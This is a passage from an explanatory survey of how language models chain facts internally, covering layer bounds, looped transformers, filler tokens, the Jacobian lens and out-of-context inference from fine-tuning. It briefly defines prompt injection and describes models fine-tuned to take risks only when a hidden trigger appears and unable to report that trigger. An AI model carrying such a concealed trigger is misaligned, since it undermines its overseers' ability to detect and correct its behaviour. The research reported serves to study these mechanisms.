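| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The models needed three, four and five layers to get above 90%, or one more layer for each extra hop. Three chain lengths are not much evidence for a general law, though. The researchers also used amounts of data that were enough for a 12-layer model, and a shallower model might do better with more data.

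#### Why the model can't double here

In the letter task, the position for B→C can extend its link before the model has determined whether the chain passes through B. But a fact stored in the weights has no position of its own, so the model can retrieve "Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula" only after the first lookup has produced "Stevie Wonder".

To double the number of hops it covers in one step, the model would have to merge relations before applying them to an entity, for example by turning "singer of" and "mother of" into a single step. The merged step is effectively a table that lists the answer for each song. For n entities, such a table takes about n log₂ n bits, or about 20 million bits for a million entities. The vector at one position in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, which is only about 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A model could store merged tables in its weights instead,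 but with 20 relations it would need 400 tables for two hops and 160,000 for four.

A table for the 500 people in Yao and colleagues' larger dataset would take only about 4,500 bits, so lack of room is not the whole explanation. But to build the table during a forward pass, the model would have to look up hundreds of facts at once, most of them irrelevant to the question.

Yao and colleagues use a similar argument to prove a lower bound on the number of layers. Their questions name the relations before the person, so the model processes the relations without knowing whom the question is about. What it passes on to the last few positions must be enough to distinguish every possible merged relation. For some sets of relations, the number of these grows exponentially with the number of hops k, which gives

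L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where L is the number of layers, p the bits per number, d the width of the vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16 bits, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops, and the evidence that a four-hop question needs about five layers comes entirely from the experiments.

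The proof also assumes that the person in the question does not affect where the model attends. It covers the worst case, but some sets of relations have shortcuts, as the path-star graph does.

### What one attention layer cannot do

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a better-known bound for facts in the prompt. Suppose the prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each mother, then asks for the profession of John's mother. The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows the mothers' professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

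Grace only has to send the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know which mother matters, so she has to send the whole list of professions. If there are n possible professions, this takes about n log₂ n bits.

A single attention layer has the same problem. At the position where the model answers, each attention head receives only a weighted sum of d numbers from Faye's sentences, plus one number for scaling it. With H heads and p bits per number, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong if

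H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

For a model with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and 16-bit precision, the left side is about 148,000 bits, so the bound applies only above roughly 11,000 people. A prompt describing that many people would contain about 22,000 sentences, but the model's context window holds only 1,024 tokens.

Peng and colleagues point out that the proof fails for more than one layer, and every large language model discussed so far has many. The proof also does not cover facts stored in the weights. Even for one layer, the minimum error rate it guarantees is always below one in three. The researchers add that Grace's half of the task hardly matters, since the same argument applies to a long list of birthplaces followed by a question about Einstein's. So the bound mainly limits how much information one attention layer can bring to a position, and is not specific to chaining facts.

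*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this line of work to several layers. It proves that a transformer with L layers cannot solve a certain composition task with L steps when Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the size of the task. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem would apply to a model with GPT-2's dimensions only if n had more than 1,300 digits. Yao and colleagues note that this task is more complicated than following a chain of facts. None of these theorems establishes how many hops a current model can make.

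### Running the same layers again

More layers give a model more time, but the later layers must also store the facts they need. Looped transformers, which had already repaired two-hop questions that end in an unexposed fact, avoid this second problem because every pass can reach the same stored facts. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested them on much longer chains. If h is the model's set of vectors and f is a stack of four layers, each pass computes

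h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

Two passes take the model through eight layers with the weights of only four.

The first experiments used two-hop questions, with the same numbers of entities and facts as Wang and colleagues. A four-layer model without loops and an ordinary eight-layer model both failed completely on unexposed facts. With two passes, the four-layer model learned to combine these facts after about 7,000 epochs (rounds through the training data). With four passes, it needed about 2,000 epochs and less computing time.

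The looped model learned in three stages:

1. It memorised its training examples, and the logit lens often found the answer without the bridge entity.
2. It began to answer new combinations of exposed facts, and the bridge entity became readable before the answer.
3. Once it was almost perfect on these, it began to combine unexposed facts. This came at around 10,000 epochs, whereas memorisation had taken around 100.

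The ordinary eight-layer model went through only the first two stages. On unexposed facts, it didn't identify the bridge entity until layer 7, which left almost no layers for the second lookup.

Looping doesn't guarantee this result. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer trained with two passes was far from perfect on new two-hop questions, especially those that used unexposed facts. One possible reason is that the model's training data had two composed questions per exposed fact, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues had found that models generalise sooner when this ratio is higher.

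#### Chains longer than those in training

For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations. They started with two-hop questions and added questions one hop longer each time the model reached 95% accuracy. With six passes the model learned chains of up to 13 hops, and with eight it learned chains of up to 16. Eight passes through four layers make 32 layers in sequence, or about two per hop. A model trained with a varying number of passes needed over 1.3 million steps to master four hops, but comparatively few more steps to reach 19.

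The researchers could also run extra passes after training. To compare models fairly, they trained them all on chains of up to 12 hops. Without extra passes, the models had struggled with chains longer than those in their training. With extra passes, the model trained with six could follow 14 hops. The model trained with eight could follow 19, as could one trained with a number that varied between two and eight. Extra passes did not help models trained with four or fewer.

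An earlier version of this experiment seemed even more successful, as models trained on up to 40 hops answered 80-hop questions. Patching showed that the answers depended mainly on the last few relations in the question. Several entities in that dataset could share an object, so different chains could merge and the starting point could no longer affect the answer. The researchers then made each relation pair every entity with a different object, which ruled out this shortcut and lowered the range to the figures above.

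In the main run of the model trained with varying numbers of passes, going beyond 15 passes gave no further improvement on longer chains. The right answer's lead in score over its closest rival grew at first, peaked and then shrank. Kohli and colleagues call this overthinking. The lead peaked lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline could erase it. Varying the number of passes in training slowed the decline, but feeding the question in again at each pass, which had helped in other work, did not solve the problem.

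The size of these gains also depends on the model's starting weights. Kohli and colleagues started certain weights at zero, so that each pass initially left the vectors unchanged. With ordinary starting weights, five runs of the same model gave very different results, and some didn't benefit from extra passes.

All of these models are small and process strings of symbols. Larger looped language models include Huginn and Ouro. Kohli and colleagues report that one study of Huginn with the logit lens found little evidence of latent reasoning. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines how later passes redirect two-hop retrieval in Ouro.

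### What writing out the steps adds

A chain of thought also lets a model run more layers in sequence, because each token it writes allows a new pass starting from the bottom layer. A 32-layer model that writes ten tokens can pass a result through 320 layers, and every pass can use all the stored facts.

Only the chosen token goes from the last layer of one forward pass to the first layer of the next, whereas a looped model passes on its full vectors. One token from a vocabulary of about 129,000 carries at most 17 bits. A few tokens are still enough to name Stevie Wonder, and the next lookup needs only his name.

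When the links are in the prompt, a transformer can make up for having few layers by writing out intermediate steps, but this is slow. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer has to write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless the layer is very wide. A deeper model can double the number of hops it follows with each layer, so it doesn't need to write any steps.

### Blank positions before the answer

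Dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer also give a model extra tokens. Greenblatt, for example, used the numbers 1 to 300. Unlike written steps, these tokens do not carry results back to the bottom layer, but they can still help.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at such positions. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21% to 24%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi's from 27% to 36%. On a task with two successive steps, naming the last letter of a state's capital, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%.

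In the addition task, the logit lens showed the first atomic number at the first few dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

To test whether the model used these values, the researchers replaced what it had stored at the dots with the contents from a question that differed in one element. The other question's answer rose from 88th to 18th place in DeepSeek's ranking. For the first element, replacing the contents of only the 12 positions where its atomic number was most often readable produced 93% of this rise.

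Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 most prominent tokens from the blank positions and asked another language model what the first model had been computing. For questions the first model answered correctly, the better of two judge models identified the values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. Part of this success came from contextual clues among the tokens, such as the names of elements.

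A task with simple equations shows how adding dots differs from a chain of thought. Without dots, DeepSeek worked out the intermediate values at the answer position, with later steps in higher layers. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This suggests that the dots gave DeepSeek more room for the same computation, not a longer sequence of steps. However, the comparison covers only one task and relies on averages over many questions.

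## How several facts are held and combined at once

To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek had to recall two facts and keep both until it could combine them. Comparing two birth dates requires the same steps. Since neither lookup depends on the other, the number of layers matters less here than how much a model can keep in its vectors at once.

### Stored facts and active concepts

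Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers at each position. Its weights could store about 54 billion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, while the vector at one position has room for about 82,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The weights stay the same for every prompt, but the model computes new vectors each time. A stored fact affects an answer only if the prompt leads the model to bring it into those vectors.

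If each concept had its own number in the vector, there would be room for only 5,120 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model instead gives each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap slightly, which makes room for many more. The vector is then a sum of the concepts that are active:

h = Σ_i a_i u_i

Here u_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, and a_i is how active that concept is. Most of the a_i are zero. To read off how active concept j is, take the dot product with its direction:

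u_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (u_j · u_i)

The second term is interference from the other active concepts. As in the associative memory, random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so k active concepts of strength 1 cause interference of about √(k/d). With d = 5,000 and 25 active concepts, this is about 0.07. Among 100,000 inactive concepts, the highest false reading is about 0.3, well below the reading of about 1 for an active concept. With 500 active concepts, the highest false reading is about 1.4, so the readings no longer reliably separate active concepts from inactive ones. A trained model's directions aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a vector can represent a huge number of concepts as long as few are active together.

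### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that Anthropic's Claude models keep active while they work out an answer. The logit lens reads a vector from a middle layer as if it were already in the format of the last one. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, first converts the vector with a matrix J_ℓ:

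J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a tiny change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t would change the final vector at position t′, where t′ ≥ t. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix W_U. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

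Because of the averaging, the lens picks out directions that tend to make the model output a word now or later, whatever the context. Each token in the vocabulary has one such direction per layer. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these directions.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the internal vector lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

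The Dallas example showed that this kind of swap can work but not how often. Across 50 two-hop prompts, the same kind of swap changed the answer to match the new bridge entity in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "ant" direction might contain some of the direction for "6", so the swap might insert the answer directly. To check for this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the bridge entity took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

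Another test used a representation of the bridge entity that did not come from the lens. For each entity, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied it in different ways, then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value.

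### One concept for several questions

If a model holds "France" in a common format, it should be able to use the same vector to find the capital, the currency or the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests this by making the same change on several prompts, replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, yuan as the currency, Asia as the continent and Chinese as the language. So the model does not need a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

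This example worked better than most. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53%. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because its directions for them do not match those of the corresponding words. Swaps also tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

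### How many concepts fit

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many concepts are active at once by rebuilding the model's vectors from lens directions, adding one at a time until the next helped no more than a random direction would. They needed about 25 in the middle layers. Together, these directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, so most of the vector consists of something else.

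Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several words can describe one thing. In another test, the model read a list of 80 unrelated words. At any point, only about six of the words it had read appeared among the top 25 in the lens across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two appeared in a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read, so it was evidently representing the category. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

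This limit applies to one position at a time. Attention can still retrieve what the model computed at earlier positions, so a model comparing two people's birth dates can keep each date at the position of that person's name until the comparison. The researchers also found that a model could hold two concepts at the same position, but had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept.

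### What fails without these concepts

The researchers then removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the test would affect its internal reasoning more than its output. In the version that covered the most layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero.

Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. Its scores on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps. This fits the idea that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

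The researchers describe tasks where performance holds up as automatic and those where it drops as flexible, but they cannot predict which group a task will fall into. For example, among tests of factual recall, scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU barely changed, while scores on the trivia questions of TriviaQA fell sharply.

The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representation. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The result held across eight passages. A model can therefore hold the same information in more than one form, and changing the form it uses to answer questions need not change the others.

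The method of removal can also affect the conclusion. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tested a model with a known workspace and a second route around it. In two training runs, setting the workspace to zero reduced correct answers by only 22 and 6, whereas filling it with contents from other inputs reduced them by 96 and 84. Zeroing did less damage because the model had been exposed to an empty workspace during training. Claude had no such training, but the example shows that a model may still be using a component even if deleting it has little effect.

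### What the lens misses

The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection", an instruction hidden in text that a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this limit explains some of the failed swaps. They also report that they can't interpret some readouts, that the lens reveals little in the first third of the layers, and that they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

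Averaging can also hide effects. If a direction makes "Lula" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens would miss it even though it has an effect in every context. The derivative also describes only tiny changes, whereas a swap makes a large one. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues show that the lens favours directions whose effects are strong and coherent as they pass through the network. They take no position on whether such directions form a workspace. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), Yan, Ding and colleagues find that the lens mostly reflects a few concepts the model is likely to express soon.

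A list of active words also leaves out how the words fit together. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier could tell who did what from the internal vectors of three open models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right about 98% to 99% of the time when given the full vector at the end of the sentence, but only 57% to 59% of the time when given the J-space part, slightly worse than when given a random part of the same size.

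The models therefore represent who did what, but mostly outside the J-space. However, removing the ten most active lens directions at the person's name reduced one model's accuracy on such questions from 99% to 74%, so the J-space may still contribute in some models. To combine facts about two people's ages, a model must likewise keep track of which age belongs to whom.

### Replications on open models

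Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's internal vectors, so independent tests have to use other models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, ran such a test on Qwen3.6-27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he reports that they replicated that paper's core claims with a lens built from only 25 short prompts. He finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results convincing, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

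*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested the effect of removing the concept that a question was about. Qwen kept its original answer in 72% of cases, and the looped models Ouro and Huginn kept theirs in 71% and 61%. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer, so the effect is specific to the concept. In Ouro, removing a concept during only the second loop had no effect, because later loops could reconstruct it.

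On a smaller scale, *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, applied the lens to a version of the spider prompt in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" first appeared at layer 21 with this lens, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the readout, but the article did not report a swap on Gemma.

Dawlah and colleagues tried to swap one person for another, such as a doctor for a nurse, but the effect was close to zero in all three models. They made each change in a single layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues kept theirs in place across a band of layers, which gave the model less chance to restore the original concept. The failure is therefore better evidence of how much intervention a swap needs than of whether the original results were right.

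### How far the workspace comparison holds

Gurnee and colleagues named the workspace after global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop the theory, assess the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They are enthusiastic about the result and see a real parallel in the limited capacity of the J-space and in the use of one concept for many tasks.

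They also point to differences. The brain version of the theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions that share units with everything else. Feedback loops can sustain activity in the brain, but a transformer's forward pass runs only from the bottom layer to the top. Entry into the human workspace is also all or nothing, and later experiments on Claude found something similar for ambiguous inputs. Dehaene and Naccache consider it unclear whether the capacity limits resemble those in people. These differences don't affect the evidence that the model uses the same active concept to answer different questions.

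### Adding up clues

Nanda considers another explanation for some of the swaps. Given a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might link champagne to Frenchness in general and separately work out that the answer is a capital. Adding the two could produce "Paris" without the model looking up the capital of France. He thinks this is unlikely because Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the country worked better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers. But on some prompts in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well.

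Models seem to recall single facts partly by addition. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as one asking which country the Colosseum is in. Some attention heads raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, whatever the question, while others raise the scores of country names, whatever the subject. "Italy" gains from both, so it can get the highest score even if no single contribution would have been enough.

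The same method can find the overlap between two clues. Suppose a model has to name a singer who was born in Michigan and recorded for Motown, and considers only four candidates. Each clue adds 2 to the score of every singer who fits it (the scores are invented):

| Singer | Born in Michigan | Recorded for Motown | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevie Wonder | 2 | 2 | 4 | 78% |
| Madonna | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
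| Marvin Gaye | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Dolly Parton | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

With the Michigan clue alone, Wonder and Madonna would tie at 44%, but the second clue separates them. Softmax turns each score s into a probability proportional to e^s. Since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, adding scores multiplies the support from the two clues. The model needs no bridge entity and can process both clues in the same layers.

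Addition only approximates "and", however. If the model associated Madonna so strongly with Michigan that this clue gave her 5 points, she would beat Wonder by 5 to 4 without ever having recorded for Motown. A model can therefore know every relevant fact and still give an answer that fits only one clue. (A real model would also have to consider Diana Ross, who fits both.)

### Several candidates at once

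A model may also have more than one candidate for the bridge entity. Suppose it gives a painter a 60% chance of being Spanish and a 40% chance of being Portuguese, and has to name the capital of the painter's country. It could use only Spain and retrieve Madrid, or use both countries and score Madrid and Lisbon according to those probabilities.

*Distributional Reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) found evidence for the second method. In the middle layers of the models it studied, several possible bridge entities were active at once, and the corresponding answers were active at the output. A linear map from the bridge entities to the answers described much of this relationship. The pattern shows how a model spreads activation across possible answers, but it doesn't guarantee a correct one, since it appeared even when the model lacked the facts it needed.

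Other evidence suggests that models don't always keep several possibilities active. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a blend of two countries' input vectors in place of a country's name. In the early layers, the internal vector reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it was usually close to the vector for one country or the other. The two findings are compatible, because settling how to read a word is a different task from recalling several possible answers to a question. Still, a model may resolve an ambiguity in the prompt before the second lookup.

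Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how far a model could take this if it were free to pass vectors back to itself. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its last vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. Suppose a prompt describes a graph in which A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. A written chain has to choose between B and C. A vector can include both:

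- After one step: A + B + C
- After two steps: A + B + C + D + E

The model can then check which of two possible destinations is in the sum. Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can search a graph this way in a number of steps equal to the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its points. The best known method using written tokens for a fixed-depth transformer needs on the order of n² steps for n points. Zhu and colleagues also found that small models learned to hold several paths at once without being directly trained to do so. As in the earlier calculation, every extra entity in the sum adds interference. These graphs were also in the prompt, so the result does not show that a model can search its stored facts in the same way.

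### Comparing two stored facts

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could classify and compare facts they had learned from biographies of invented people. The models could recall an attribute such as a person's birth date or major. But unless they wrote out the relevant attributes first, they did badly at classifying them, for example by saying whether someone was born in an even month, and at comparing the attributes of two people. Models trained on examples with these written steps still did badly when they had to answer immediately. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in GPT-4.

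Wang and colleagues' small transformer learned to compare stored ages after very long training, so the architecture allows such comparisons. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also stored the facts but had not learned to compare them.

Newer models can sometimes combine two stored numbers. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 did so on roughly a quarter of the atomic-number sums. An exact sum is harder than a comparison, which depends only on which number is larger, but it is also much harder to guess. DeepSeek's errors on these sums resemble those of Allen-Zhu and Li's models, since it recalled both numbers but failed to add them.

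## How a model infers a hidden rule from many scattered facts

To add two atomic numbers, a model needs two facts that it already stores. But suppose its training documents only give examples of a function, such as 2 becoming 7, 5 becoming 16 and 10 becoming 31, and none of them states the rule. The model can't reach that rule by following a chain from one stored fact to the next. If it can state the rule with no examples in the prompt, it probably connected the examples during training, as its weights changed to fit them all.

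In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model draws a general conclusion from many observations, and out-of-context because the observations aren't in the prompt. In their definition, researchers generate documents that each depend on some hidden information z, such as the rule, and fine-tune a model on them. They then ask questions of a different kind, which the model can answer well only if it has learned z. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain later examples.

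### A city known only by its distances

In the best-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give the distance and direction between "City 50337" and known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but this was not stated in any training document. In one example, its distance from Sydney was 16,900 km.

Many places fit this description. The points 16,900 km from Sydney form a circle about 18,800 km long, which passes through western Europe, West Africa and eastern Canada. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km and rounded to the nearest hundred, so the true distance could be anything from 16,650 to 17,150 km. The possible locations therefore form a band 500 km wide, with about the same area as China.

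Another training example put the city 11,800 km from Santiago in Chile. Suppose a third, invented here, put it 3,200 km from Cairo. The true distances of five candidates are:

| Candidate | From Sydney (given as 16,900 km) | From Santiago (given as 11,800 km) | From Cairo (given as 3,200 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 16,960 | 11,650 | 3,210 |
| Brussels | 16,750 | 11,890 | 3,210 |
| London | 16,990 | 11,670 | 3,510 |
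| Halifax, Canada | 16,820 | 8,710 | 8,070 |
| Bamako, Mali | 16,850 | 8,380 | 4,470 |

Paris, London, Brussels, Halifax and Bamako all fit the Sydney distance. The Santiago distance excludes Halifax and Bamako, and the Cairo distance excludes London. Brussels still fits, because it is as far from Cairo as Paris is. It is about 240 km further from Santiago than Paris is, but the random error in a single example can hide that difference. Averaging over 100 independent distances reduces the error to about 12 km, which is small enough to tell the two cities apart. The training data compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't copy the location of a neighbour.

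Training changes the weights slightly on each example to bring the model's output for City 50337 closer to the right distance, rather than working through a table like this. Treating the codename like Halifax would give the right distance to Sydney, but only treating it like Paris gives the right distance in every example. Language models already lay out known cities by latitude and longitude, so training may only have to find where the codename belongs.

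Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, giving each copy about 5,000 examples per city for five hidden cities. When asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They also had to choose a common local food from five options. Even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right one a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

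The food question requires a further step, from the city to what people eat there. Models often fail at such steps when fine-tuning teaches them the facts directly, as in the two-hop curse. One possible reason for the difference is that the distance examples train the model to use the codename as a place, whereas a direct statement mainly trains it to output a name.

### The other four tasks

| Task | One training example | Hidden information | Result for GPT-3.5 |
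|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The coin's chance of landing heads | Above baseline on the direction of the bias, but weak on its exact size |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function's definition | Correct definitions for most simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function name | Which two of five functions produced the data | Above baseline but poor |
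| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several named variables is odd or even | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | 80% probability on the right value |

The coins show how much evidence a model can combine. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each document contained only one flip. When asked directly, all the models preferred the answer 80%, including those trained on a 70% coin. However, models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The weights therefore held information that the models' most likely answers did not reveal.

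In the functions task, the models could also work backwards from an output to its input, although they had seen only the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't prevent this because a model that has learned a simple function can invert it using what it knows from pretraining, which wouldn't work for an arbitrary pair of names.

A fine-tuned model might answer "Paris" only because Paris is famous. For questions without answer options, the researchers measured how often a model gave the same answer when the prompt contained a different codename. For multiple-choice questions about the cities, they compared the fine-tuned model with the original one. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines on all five tasks, though not on every type of question. For example, GPT-3.5 couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one.

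GPT-3.5 still favoured famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers chose famous cities for this reason, so the 56% comes from favourable cases. The models were also weak at applying one hidden function to the output of another. They did only 6% better than the baseline, even though the researchers had trained them to do this with other functions.

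GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers tested both. They left out the functions task because fine-tuning GPT-4 on it would have cost too much. The results suggest that larger models are better at this kind of inference, but the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them. Results from Llama 3 on the parity task were similar.

### Giving the same examples in the prompt

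A model that stores thousands of distances might work out the city only when someone asks. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, and had it answer immediately. The prompted model did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parities.

The fine-tuned models were trained on many more examples, up to 32,000 relevant ones in the parity task. But increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. A model that can't identify the city from 200 distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling distances from its weights during one forward pass. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned the hidden values during fine-tuning.

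They chose tasks that would show what fine-tuning can do and didn't try to improve the prompts, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally better. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) compares fine-tuning with putting the whole training dataset in a model's prompt. On syllogisms, a fine-tuned model that could reason in text before answering did about as well as the model with the dataset in its prompt. These tasks require combining facts stated in the training data, not finding a rule behind them, but the result shows that writing out the steps can recover conclusions from facts in the weights.

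### Adding one direction to the model's vectors

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that fine-tuning often does something very simple. They repeated the cities and functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They also trained some models to always choose the riskier of two options and others to always choose the safer one, without labelling the options as risky or safe. Afterwards, the models could report whether they tended to take risks.

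The researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a single layer. Such an adapter could add a different vector for every input. To see whether it did, they collected the vectors it added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 positions in an unrelated passage about a naval pursuit. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. The adapter's effect was therefore close to

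h → h + c v

where h is the layer's usual output, v is a fixed direction, and the number c sets the size and sign of the push.

Next they trained a vector v without an adapter. Adding it worked at least as well as the adapter on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as caution or Tokyo, and uses it for many purposes. Training would then find a vector that pushes the model towards the concept, because this improves its answers to the training examples, and its answers to other questions would change too. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the direction from a model trained to be cautious, the top words included "cautious" and "lowering".

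On the risk task, the researchers added the vector at the last position of every prompt, so it changed the model's choices in general. But on the city and function tasks, they added it only at the codename, so it changed what the codename meant.

Some of their results are hard to explain as a push towards an existing concept. If v moved a codename straight to the model's ordinary vector for London, it should resemble the difference between the vectors for "London" and the codename, but the learned vectors had little in common with such differences. Repeated training runs also produced noticeably different vectors. For Tokyo, the logit lens showed only meaningless fragments. The result also depends on the fine-tuning method, as adapters in every layer failed almost completely on the cities and functions.

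Wang and colleagues also did not test the explanation on the coins, the parities or the mixture of functions. The mixture would be an especially useful test, since the prompt contains no codename to attach a vector to. In another task, they trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared. The models learned to do this but couldn't report that they had a trigger. The adapter and the single vector both failed, so this result isn't evidence for or against the explanation.

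In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer a different account, based on a one-layer transformer. They argue that models learn to associate facts with implications from very few examples, whether or not one causes the other. If everyone from Lisbon in the training data happened to prefer tea, such a model would predict that a new person from Lisbon prefers tea. The same process could therefore produce both correct inferences and hallucinations.

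### Harmless examples that add up to a trait

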